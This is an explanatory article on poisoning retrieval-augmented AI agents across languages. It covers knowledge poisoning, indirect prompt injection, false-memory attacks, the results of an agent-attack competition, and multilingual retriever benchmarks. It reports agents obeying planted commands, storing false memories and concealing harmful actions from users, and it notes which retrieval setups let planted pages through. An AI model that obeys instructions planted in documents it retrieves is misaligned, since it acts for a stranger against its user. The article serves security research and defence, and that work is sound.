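# Retrieval-augmented AI agents and poisoned documents across languages

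## What does it mean to poison an agent's sources, and where does language come in?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. Examples include a company assistant that checks the staff handbook before replying and a chatbot that searches the web. A retrieval-augmented agent can also act, for example by sending an email, calling another program or writing a note to its own memory. In both cases, somebody else wrote most of what the model reads. Anyone who can add a text to the collection, by editing a wiki page or publishing a website, has some chance of influencing what the system says or does.

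Much of the safety training and screening around these systems is in English. It is hard to say whether this leaves them more exposed in other languages, because poor language support can either help or hinder an attack. A filter that handles Swahili badly may let a planted Swahili document through, but if the retriever also handles Swahili badly, it may never find the document.

### One request from start to finish

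Suppose an employee asks an assistant when the office library closes on Fridays, and wants a desk there for the last hour. The system turns this query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. It has already done the same for the documents in its collection, usually after cutting the long ones into passages. The retriever, the component that picks which documents the model will read, compares the query's embedding with the stored ones and returns the closest few. (Some retrievers match words instead. The standard method of that kind is BM25.)

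Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write retrieval-augmented generation as R = LLM(p, q, E_K(q, D)). Here q is the query, D the collection, E_K(q, D) the K texts most similar to the query, p the system's standing instructions and R the answer. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved texts as parts of a single input, so a poisoned text can affect the answer once it is retrieved.

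Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's candidates and passes on the best few. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a product-search pipeline in which the retriever supplied ten candidates, the reranker passed on five, and the answering model recommended three. Some systems also use a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It may check the query, the retrieved documents, the finished answer, or some combination.

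Then the model reads what is left and replies or acts. In the example, it gives the closing time and books the desk. It may also store a note that this employee likes to work late on Fridays, and the note can come back in a later conversation. A planted text can therefore affect the assistant long after the original document is gone. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested in May 2026 whether a planted document could make an assistant store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 did so in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing the false memory in 15 of the 200 cases where it concerned an action.

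### False facts, planted commands and poisoned training data

Knowledge poisoning means planting false content in a source so that the system repeats it. For example, someone adds a page to the office wiki that gives the library's closing time as three o'clock instead of six. When an employee asks, the assistant retrieves the page and answers three. The model works normally but uses false information, and nothing on the page looks like a command. Zhang, Xin and colleagues give the example of a system that names Tim Cook when someone asks who runs OpenAI.

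Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user. This time the wiki page gives the right closing time, but it also includes a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the canteen's soup in every reply. Every fact in the answer may be correct, but the assistant is following a stranger's instructions. If it had a booking tool, it could follow a stranger's instructions about bookings too.

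Researchers do not always distinguish false facts from planted commands (Zhang, Xin and colleagues count commands planted in a collection as one form of poisoning), and a single document can contain both. But they work differently. Whether a false fact succeeds depends on what else the retriever returns. In the 2025 benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers, one knowledge-poisoning attack succeeded on 62% of questions from a standard set, but on only 3% after the researchers added many correct texts to the collection. A planted command does not have to outweigh other evidence, but the model must understand it and treat it as binding.

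Both differ from poisoning training data, where the attacker tampers with the text a model learns from and so changes the model itself. Attacks on a retrieval collection leave the model and the retriever unchanged, as Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, adds that the attacker needs access only to the collection. Deleting the document normally ends the attack, unless an agent has already copied something from it into memory.

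### From 2023 to the arenas of 2026

In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it against applications built on language models, including a simulated search engine running on GPT-4. That October, Zhong and colleagues found that 50 passages planted in a collection of financial documents could get into the Contriever retriever's top 20 results for more than 94% of questions. They measured only retrieval, not a language model's answers. In February 2024, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval and answering together in *PoisonedRAG*. With five planted texts per targeted question in a collection of about 2.68 million clean ones, a system of that time gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions.

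For agents, the reference point in 2026 is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The agents used tools such as email and shopping accounts, wrote code, or operated a computer screen. Generally, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the planted text had the attacker's intended effect, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

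The organisers placed each planted text directly in front of the agent, so retrieval played no part in these rates. Participants could also see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to bring about, which is more than most real attackers know, so the paper calls its rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. In Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that even 0.5% is serious for an agent that processes thousands of outside inputs a day. That is a fair warning, but the rate applies only to hostile inputs, and most inputs are not hostile. The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. When the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%, about five times their rates in the contest, because this count left out the participants'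 many failed attempts.

Gray Swan has repeated the arena several times, most recently in August 2026, and by November a larger challenge against agents in their production setups was under way, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Testing in other languages has not kept pace. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted commands published in October, uses only English for its tasks, attacks and grading instructions, and lists robustness across languages among the areas not examined.

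### Which languages count as weaker

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020) provides the usual scale, which sorts languages by their amount of labelled and unlabelled data into six classes, from 0 (almost none) to 5 (the most). Class 5 has seven languages, including English and Japanese. Russian is in class 4, Urdu in class 3, and Zulu in class 2. According to *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), class 0 has 2,191 of the roughly 2,500 languages on the scale.

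Researchers still use the label loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found that papers on language technology apply it, or a similar term, to 1,073 languages in their titles and abstracts, including some with over a billion speakers. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource: text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel translations. Nearly 74% score below 10. Massoud and Ahmadi warn that the combined score works better as an overview than as a predictor of performance on a given task, so researchers still need to measure how well a particular retriever or filter handles a language.

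### Two rival expectations

The more familiar expectation is that exposure rises in languages that models handle less well, because safety training and filters miss more there. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, named a version of this worry "multilingual prompt injection". Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uses the term for embedding hostile instructions in non-English text, inside documents, web pages or tool outputs, that an agent takes in and acts on "but that English-centric screening overlooks".

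That definition assumes that the planted text reaches the agent and that the agent understands it well enough to comply. Neither is certain in a language the system handles poorly, which is a reason to expect the opposite, that exposure falls in weaker languages.

Both ideas have a common source in work on harmful requests that users type in themselves. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sent GPT-4 the same malicious requests in translation. In low-resource languages 35% of its replies were harmful, against 1% in high-resource ones. But it also produced a relevant reply to only 80% of the low-resource requests, against nearly all of the others. By the paper's formula the harmful rate leaves irrelevant replies out, so the two figures can be multiplied: 0.35 × 0.80 gives 28% of all low-resource requests ending in a harmful reply, still far above 1%. For GPT-4 at that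 time, then, poor comprehension offset only a small part of the poor safeguards. (Shen and colleagues count Urdu as low-resource, incidentally, although it sits in the upper half of the six-class scale.)

Some newer models don't fit this pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages and found that 22 were most vulnerable in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones, so greater vulnerability in English is specific to certain model families.

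The researchers checked Grok's responses to see whether these models were safer in Swahili or Bengali only because they did not understand the request. They found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the gap. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested two much smaller models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in Indian languages, suggests instead that some of the apparent robustness in low-resource languages may come from weaker generation. The findings may differ because of model size. A large 2026 model may understand Swahili well enough that incomprehension no longer protects it much, while a small model still benefits from it.

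These studies examine how a model handles direct requests in a given language. None of them tests attacks delivered through documents, so they don't cover retrieval or document screening. Even for direct prompts, it is unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, the filters around it, or both, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, which recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

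### The risk as a product of four chances

The two expectations are easier to compare when the path of a planted document is broken into steps:

risk = (chance that the document enters the source) × (chance that the retriever picks it) × (chance that the filter lets it through) × (chance that the model acts on it)

Reranking belongs to the second factor. "Acts on it" covers both repeating a false fact and obeying a command. Each factor is conditional on the one before. The third is the share of planted documents picked by the retriever that the filter then lets through, which may differ from the filter's pass rate on a general test set. Pulipaka and colleagues express the success of memory attacks in the same way, as the product of the rates for writing the false memory, retrieving it later and using it. In one of their setups, where a separate program managed the memory, all three steps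 succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour, depending on the model.

The conditions matter because the steps interact. In the product-search pipeline of Yin and colleagues, which used Qwen3-8B as both reranker and answering model, one type of planted command was the most effective of seven attacks at raising a document's rank in the reranker's list, provided the researchers guaranteed the document a place among the candidates. Without that guarantee, only about 59% of the documents carrying the command survived retrieval, because the added text weakened their match with the query. Across all seven attacks, roughly a fifth of documents in tenth place dropped out this way. Multiplying the best retrieval rate from one paper by the best rate of obeying planted commands from another could therefore easily produce a success rate that no real attack achieves.

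Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, also found that different components govern different steps. They tested 432 configurations, with Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b as the answering models. The type of retriever, the dataset and the number of documents retrieved had the most influence on whether poisoned text was retrieved, while the answering model and the make-up of the databases had a major effect on whether that text then changed the answer. BM25 retrieved more of their poisoned passages than the embedding-based retriever did. Zhong and colleagues had found the reverse in 2023, when their attack had no effect on BM25, so which retriever is more vulnerable depends on the kind of text planted.

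Planted content that reaches the model also often fails to control it. In tests published in August 2026, *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) counted full success in 5.6% of 14,560 agent runs. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but did not meet the test's standard for even partial success. *SearchInject* (2026) confirmed no case in which Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini obeyed its planted texts, although all 104 entered the top five search results. A few cases remained unresolved. Both are small models that answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly, so the result may reflect their limited ability more than any resistance to the attack.

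An invented example shows how the two expectations can both be right. Take the document as already planted, so that the first factor is 1 in both languages, and suppose the following chances:

| Step (all figures invented) | English | Weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever picks the document | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Filter lets it through | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Model acts on it | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Risk with the filter | 0.030 | 0.035 |
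| Risk without the filter | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The weaker language is slightly more exposed with the filter in place, but without it English is more than twice as exposed, because the system finds and follows English documents more reliably. This assumes that the documents the filter used to block are as persuasive as the ones it let through. With the filter, the weaker language is more exposed only if the filter's pass rate there is more than 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1, times the English rate. In the example it is 2.5 times. A pass rate of 0.21 instead of 0.25 would have made the two languages about equally exposed.

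Improving a filter can widen the gap in risk between languages. If better training halves the English pass rate to 0.05 and leaves the other language's rate unchanged, the English risk drops to 0.015 while the other stays at 0.035. The gap grows fourfold, although no one is less safe than before.

An experiment on a different problem found something close to this reversal. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tried to extract invented personal details from 100 English documents by asking in five languages. With only a pattern-matching filter on the output, names and addresses leaked from 87.5% of the relevant documents for English queries and 42.5% for Swahili ones. When they added a model to screen incoming queries, the leak rate fell to zero for English, Chinese and German queries, but was still 7.5% for Arabic and 17.5% for Swahili.

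Nobody had planted anything in those documents, so the study supports the example's logic but not its numbers. The study is also narrow in scope. Qwen2.5-7B did the translating, screening and answering, and translation may have obscured the purpose of some Swahili queries. When Mistral-7B did the screening instead, it blocked 1,498 of 1,500 queries across the five languages. The weak screening in Swahili may therefore be due more to Qwen2.5-7B than to the language.

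### Whose language?

"An attack in Swahili" can refer to the language of the user's request (the query language), the retrieved document (the document language), or the text planted in that document (the injection language). For example, a Kenyan user might ask a question in Swahili, and the system might retrieve an English web page containing a command in Arabic. Two languages allow eight combinations. In knowledge poisoning, the planted text is often the entire document, in which case the document and injection languages are the same.

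The query language, document language and injection language affect different steps. How well the retriever matches a query to a document depends on the languages of both. The injection language matters most for filters that screen documents and for whether the model understands a planted command. A filter on incoming requests checks only the query, so it can't detect planted text in any language.

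Published studies vary different ones of these three languages. Li and colleagues changed the query language and kept the documents in English. Pulipaka and colleagues, in their multilingual test, changed the document language and left the planted text in English. The Frontier Model Forum's definition concerns the injection language and does not address the user's language. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) varied the prompt between English, Tamil and a mixture of the two, but does not compare the languages because it had so few runs per condition. If attack success rose when the query language changed and fell when the document language changed, the results would not contradict each other, and their average would not describe any actual system.

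Differences in scoring are a further obstacle to comparing studies. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) marked the same saved answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 100 questions in two ways. When they counted every answer that contained the attacker's false claim as a failure, there were 60 failures both with and without a defence called TrustRAG, so the defence appeared useless. When they counted only answers that endorsed the claim, failures fell from 35 to 11 with TrustRAG, because many of the defended answers mentioned the claim to question or reject it. Two studies of the same language could differ by that much just because they marked answers differently.

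## How well do retrievers work outside English, and which languages do they favour?

A retriever's chance of picking a planted document depends partly on how well it works in the languages involved. Retrievers often do worse outside English, but the gap varies with the model and the task. It can be small when the query and all the documents share a language, and very large when a collection mixes languages, because many retrievers then rank documents partly by their language.

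### Three search tasks

In same-language search, the query and the documents are all in one language, such as Thai. In cross-language search, the query is in one language and the documents are all in another. In mixed search, the collection holds documents in several languages, and the answer may be in any of them. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls these monolingual, cross-lingual and multilingual retrieval. An agent that searches the web, or the files of a company with offices in several countries, is usually doing mixed search.

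Older cross-language systems translated the query or the documents and then searched within one language. According to a survey by Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), *Bridging Language Gaps*, most work has since moved to multilingual embeddings, which place texts in all languages in one space so they can be compared directly. This works only if a sentence and its translation get nearly the same embedding. BM25 matches words, so it needs a translation unless the two languages share names or numbers.

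### How researchers score a search

The simplest measure is recall@k, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first k results. If a collection holds four relevant documents and three of them are in the top 20, recall@20 is 0.75. A related measure, Hit@20, records only whether the top 20 contains at least one passage with the answer.

Neither measure takes account of the order within those results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does. For nDCG@10, each relevant document in the top ten adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, where i is its rank. Dividing by the highest total possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1. When a query has only one relevant document, the score depends on its rank as follows:

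| Rank of the only relevant document | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/log₂2 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/log₂5 ≈ 0.43 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/log₂11 ≈ 0.29 | 1 |
| 11 or lower | 0 | 0 |

Ranking order matters because many systems pass only about five documents to the answering model. A document at rank 10 counts as found under recall@10, but the model may never receive it. Papers usually multiply nDCG by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

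### What the benchmarks contain

MIRACL tests same-language search in 18 languages. For each language, native speakers wrote a separate set of questions, and the passages come from that language's Wikipedia. CIRAL tests cross-language search, with questions in English and news passages in four African languages (Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba).

The multilingual version of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, combines many existing tests, including MIRACL. Its averages can hide large differences between tasks. *Milco* (2025) lists results for six of the benchmark's retrieval tasks, four labelled multilingual and two cross-lingual. One widely used model, gte-multilingual-base, averaged 64.7 across the six, but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 21.7 to 83.7.

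Belebele is a reading test with 488 short passages and 900 questions, which human translators put into 122 language variants. Researchers turn it into a search test by pooling the passages and testing whether the retriever finds the one each question is about. They use XQuAD, which has 240 paragraphs in 12 languages, in the same way. Since every language has the same passages and questions, no language gets a harder test than another. But these collections are tiny and consist of translations, so the scores are higher than a real system would likely get.

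### Scores by language

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Querit-Reranker*, ran Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, on all 18 MIRACL languages and then had several rerankers reorder its top 100 results. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores:

| Language | Retriever alone | With Qwen3-Reranker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| Yoruba | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| Arabic | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Hindi | 51.3 | 63.9 |
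| English | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| Swahili | 46.8 | 68.1 |

With the retriever alone, English ranks second from last among the 18 languages and Yoruba ranks third. MIRACL's English collection has about 33 million passages and its Yoruba collection about 49,000, so the retriever has to rank the right English passages above far more that only look relevant. The rankings therefore don't show that the model handles Yoruba better than English.

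The change after reranking is more informative, because the questions and documents stay the same. Swahili gained 21 points, more than any other language, while English gained about 8. Since a reranker adds no new candidates, the right Swahili passages must often have been in the top 100 but ranked too low. A small reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, raised Swahili by less than 5 points and slightly lowered the average over all languages.

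The same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, did best in English on a different benchmark, *PosIR* (2026), which covers ten languages. It scored 65 in English and 42 in Arabic in one set of tests, and 77 and 50 in another. With KaLM-Embedding-12B, a much larger model, the gap between the two languages was 20 points in the first set and about 10 in the second. Raw scores from a single benchmark are a poor guide to which languages a retriever handles badly.

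Tests with the same texts in every language give a fairer comparison. In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested jina-embeddings-v3 on XQuAD and measured how often it ranked the right document first. When queries and documents were in the same language, scores differed by only about seven points: 89% for English, 88% for Chinese, 86% for Spanish, 84% for Vietnamese, and 82% for both Thai and Arabic. In cross-language search, Arabic queries over English documents scored 81%, almost the same as Arabic queries over Arabic documents. English queries scored 80% over Arabic documents, compared with 89% over English ones.

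These languages all have plenty of text online; for languages with less, the evidence is thinner and the gaps look wider. Yang, Jiang and Baldwin (2025), in *Language Bias in Information Retrieval*, took the titles of 100 European Parliament debates, each in 24 official languages, and used them to search a multilingual collection of 2,589 speeches. They scored each query as 100 divided by the rank of the first relevant speech. A retriever built on XLM-R, an older multilingual model, averaged 46.5 across all languages, but 40.6 for Maltese and 30.0 for Irish. Maltese scored lower than Estonian even though the collection held more Maltese speeches, so having more documents in a language was not enough to close the gap.

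The same study measured how closely the rankings for translations of one query matched. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 100 means identical order, the XLM-R retriever averaged 11.7 for the top five results and BM25 averaged 0.6. People asking the same question in different languages would therefore have got largely different evidence.

Differences among African languages can be as large as those between African and European ones. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), Google's Gemini Embedding 001 scored 74 on recognising hate speech in Swahili and 39 in Xhosa. This is a classification task, so it tests embedding quality but not search.

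### Why mixed collections are harder

A retriever can be good at cross-language search and still fail when languages compete in one collection. The clearest demonstration comes from Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*. They built two collections from government websites of the United Arab Emirates that publish everything in English and Arabic, one on legislation and one on travel. For each document they kept only one version, chosen at random, and they also chose the language of each question at random. They then tested two retrievers, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-Large (M-E5). On the legal collection, a passage with the answer reached the top 20 in the following share of cases:

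| Query language | Document language | BGE-M3 | M-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% |

M-E5 did badly whenever the two languages differed. BGE-M3 had trouble only with English questions about Arabic documents, and there the damage carried through to the answers. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct as the answering model, 30% of these answers were correct, against 68% when both the question and the document were in English. (Amiraz and colleagues treat Arabic as a low-resource language, although Jang and colleagues, who follow the six-class scale, put it in their highest tier.)

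When the researchers then limited each search to documents in the same language as the answer, the differences between the four combinations almost vanished. M-E5 could match an English question to the right Arabic law when it searched only Arabic laws, but it failed when the search also included English laws.

The likely reason is that a multilingual embedding represents a text's language as well as its meaning, so texts in the same language look more alike than they should. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, measured the effect on Belebele passages in ten languages, with one correct passage per language for each question. For Chinese questions, M-E5-large's top 20 results included, on average, 17 irrelevant Chinese passages and 0.4 irrelevant passages from the other nine languages combined. The retriever found 26% of the correct passages for Chinese questions and 72%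 for English ones.

Kim and colleagues also showed that the language signal was causing much of the problem. They trained a small network to split each embedding into many features, switched off the features that were active for nearly every text in a given language, and rebuilt the embedding. The nDCG@20 score for Chinese questions doubled from 34 to 69, while English rose from 73 to 76. Russian stayed at about 27, so something else must have kept its score low.

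The choice of model makes a big difference. In *MIMO* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B had an average nDCG@20 of 72.6 over six tests of mixed search, compared with 59.7 for BGE-M3 and 38.9 for M-E5-large. The gap was wider on one of the six, NeuCLIR 2022, where Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 68.9 and M-E5-large scored 9.7.

### Separating relevance from language preference

Ordinary nDCG treats every translation of the right passage as equally good, so it can't show whether a retriever found the right content in the user's language. Jang and colleagues designed MLAIRE to measure content and language separately. They built a mixed-language collection from each of three sets of translated texts, Belebele, XQuAD and MLQA, and tested 33 retrievers.

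Their language preference rate looks only at the versions of the correct passage. For a Greek question, the retriever scores the Greek version, the English version and so on, and the rate is the share of questions for which the version in the query's language scores highest. Irrelevant passages play no part, so a retriever can have a high rate and still return poor results. To catch this, MLAIRE also sorts each top result into one of four groups:

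- the right content in the query's language
- the right content in another language
- the wrong content in the query's language
- the wrong content in another language

These are some of the results, all in percent:

| Retriever | XQuAD, nDCG@20 | XQuAD, language preference rate | Belebele, nDCG@200 | Belebele, language preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
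| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 25.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 59.4 | 39.3 |
| M-E5-large | 69.9 | 99.9 | 42.4 | 62.8 |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 98.8 | 7.3 | 89.8 |

A retriever that ignored language would score about 8% on XQuAD, which has 12 versions of each passage, and under 1% on Belebele, which has 122. Every retriever in the table, including pplx-embed-v1-4b, is therefore well above chance. Across all 33 retrievers, those that retrieved better tended to have a weaker preference for the query's language, but the correlations were modest (between −0.32 and −0.42) and the Belebele correlation was not statistically significant.

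The two measures have to be read together. BM25, for example, has a very low nDCG because it misses translations, yet on XQuAD it put the version in the query's language in the top 20 for 98.6% of questions. On Belebele, its top result had the right content in the right language in 50% of cases, and the right language but the wrong content in 44%. Much of its apparent preference for the query's language comes from matching words.

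When a retriever did pick a version in another language, it often chose a related language or one from the same region. Jang and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the differences between models. The makers of Qwen3-Embedding trained it partly on questions paired with passages in other languages, while the M-E5 models learned from questions and passages in the same language. That fits the results, but the models also differ in size and design, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only the training data.

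### Do retrievers favour English?

Several studies have found that retrievers favour English. Hong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report that when a collection mixes English with one other language, most multilingual retrievers tend to rank unrelated English documents above the relevant document in the query's own language. Their main measure, Max@R, is the rank by which the retriever has returned both correct documents, the English one and its translation. If these are at ranks 2 and 40, Max@R is 40. For multilingual-e5-base on XQuAD's English and Chinese texts, Max@R averaged 53 for English questions and 651 for Chinese ones.

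This shows a severe failure for Chinese questions, but we can't tell from Max@R which of the two documents was ranked low. In MLAIRE, multilingual-e5-base ranked the Chinese version above all the translations for every Chinese question, and Kim and colleagues found that the larger M-E5 model ranked irrelevant Chinese text above documents in other languages. So multilingual-e5-base probably ranked the English document low, which is the opposite of a preference for English. The paper's interpretation may better fit other models it tested, such as gte-multilingual-base, which ranked the version in the query's language first for only 54% of XQuAD questions in MLAIRE.

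Rerankers also concentrate on a few languages. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, searched Wikipedia in 13 languages with BGE-M3, which supplied 50 candidates, and had a reranker choose five. With BGE's own reranker, around 60% of the documents were in English or the query's language. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at over 70% of the top five.)

To estimate how much the reranker's language bias hurt answers, Wang and colleagues grouped the 50 candidates by language, generated a separate answer from each group and kept the best. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score for matching the correct answer rose from 48.9 to 63.6. Arabic rose from 32.7 to 53.6 and English from 70.1 to 79.3. So useful evidence was often among the candidates but not ranked in the top five. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the best of up to 13 answers will usually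 beat a single answer even if the reranker is unbiased.

A more basic objection is that English documents may rank highly because they contain the answers. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about 2,700 English search questions translated into other languages, the same kind of material that Wang and colleagues used. They report that English Wikipedia accounted for 73% of the available correct passages, German for 1.2% and Thai for 0.5%. Even a system with no language preference would return mostly English documents for such questions.

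Their analysis builds on a rank-shift measure that Park and Lee introduced in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. Retrieve documents in all languages and note their ranks.
2. Translate those in other languages into the language of the query.
3. Rank the documents again and measure how far the translated ones rise.

Suppose a French document ranks ninth for an English query and third after translation. Its content is the same, so its language lowered it by six places. The design is limited because translation can change the wording in ways that affect the match, and because a document that the retriever missed in the first step cannot move up the ranking.

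Park, Kim and colleagues argue that these scores also reflect how much text each language has and which languages' documents contain the answers. They used a regression to estimate the influence of such factors, then subtracted it. For Portuguese queries, English documents led Portuguese ones by 7.5 points before the correction and trailed them by 5.5 points after it. For Spanish queries, the English lead shrank from 6.1 points to 2.5.

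In the paper's table, after the correction, retrievers most favoured documents in the query's own language for four of the eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese). They still favoured English documents for French, Italian and Spanish queries, and very slightly favoured Japanese documents for Korean queries. These results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that the preference for English largely disappears and retrievers basically favour the query's own language.

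English does seem to have a special role in queries. In *When Does Mixing Help?*, Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026) blended the embeddings of the same query in two languages and searched with the result. With BGE-M3, adding some English to a Chinese query improved the search even when all the documents were in Chinese, but adding Chinese to an English query made searches of English documents worse.

Together, these studies are better evidence that retrievers generally favour the query's own language than that they generally favour English. This preference varies with the query language, even within a single model. In MLAIRE's XQuAD test, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the version in the query's language first for 97% of Greek questions but only 53% of English ones.

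### Taking equal numbers from each language

Amiraz and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which they call balanced retrieval. Their system took the 10 best Arabic passages and the 10 best English ones, rather than the 20 best overall, so it never had to compare passages across the two languages at this stage. Overall retrieval accuracy rose by about 3–5% for BGE-M3 and about 20% for M-E5, with no significant loss when the question and the document were in the same language.

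M-E5 gained more than BGE-M3 because its cross-language results were poor in both directions, while BGE-M3 had one weak combination out of four. The test also suited the method because it used only two languages, with half of the documents in each. Equal shares are impossible with 30 languages and 20 places, and in a two-language collection that is 95% English, they would give half of the places to 5% of the documents. Amiraz and colleagues do not resolve either problem.

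Researchers also disagree about what a good ranking would look like. Wang and colleagues retrained a reranker to choose the documents that lead to correct answers, whatever language they are in. *LAMAR* (2026) instead trained a reranker to take the query's language into account, so that users get results they can read. Jang and colleagues take a middle position. They point out that people often need evidence in their own language to check an answer, but warn against using the language preference rate as a target by itself.

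### What follows for planted documents

None of these benchmarks includes documents written to rank highly or to mislead, so any conclusion about poisoning drawn from their results is an inference.

Poor ranking can hide a false document or the true one that would correct it. The legal collection of Amiraz and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often a user would get the false document without the true one. For an English-speaking user of BGE-M3, a genuine document reaches the top 20 in 86% of cases if it is in English and 56% if it is in Arabic. Suppose a false document ranks as well as a genuine one in its language, the true answer is in a document in the other language, and the two reach the top 20 independently. The user would then get the false document without the true one in about 38% of cases (0.86 × 0.44) if the false one is in English, and about 8% (0.56 × 0.14) if it is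 in Arabic.

The same calculation for every combination gives the following chances that the user's results include the false document without the true one:

| User's language | False document | True document | BGE-M3 | M-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Arabic | 38% | 52% |
| English | Arabic | English | 8% | 5% |
| Arabic | Arabic | English | 10% | 43% |
| Arabic | English | Arabic | 7% | 6% |

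With BGE-M3, the English speaker is at greater risk, because this retriever is bad at finding Arabic corrections for English questions. With M-E5, both users are at risk from false documents in their own language. A planted text written to match the likely queries would probably rank higher than assumed in these figures. The two documents' ranks may also be linked, since a vague question makes both harder to find.

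Balanced retrieval, which reserves places in the results for each language, would help true documents in a neglected language reach the model, but it would also help planted ones. If a collection has only a few hundred documents in Maltese and the retriever reserves ten places for them, a false Maltese page faces little competition, even when the question is in English. Whether the model then relies on that page over an English one is a separate question.

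Strong multilingual retrievers bring a different risk. A planted document can affect users who search in another language only if the retriever matches meaning across languages. BM25 and the M-E5 models do this badly in mixed-language collections, so most false documents reach only people who search in the same language. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and pplx-embed-v1-4b do it well, so a single false page could reach users of many languages, including people who cannot read the page to check it.

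## Are the sources themselves easier to tamper with in smaller languages?

The first of the four chances is that a bad document enters the source and stays there. In a company's files, this depends on who is allowed to edit them. On Wikipedia, it depends on the volunteers who check edits, and each language edition has its own volunteers. On the open web, anyone can publish a page in any language, so the main difference between languages is how many reliable pages compete with a false one.

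Competition from correct texts can decide whether a poisoning attack succeeds, as the 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks showed by adding many such texts to the collection. A language with little reliable writing on a topic resembles the collection before that addition. But most of the published evidence concerns Russian and Chinese propaganda in widely spoken languages, so it is only indirect evidence about low-resource languages.

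### Propaganda links on Wikipedia

The Pravda network is a group of several hundred websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, much of it machine-translated. By early 2025 it targeted more than 83 countries and had sites in minority languages as well as official ones, according to CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*.

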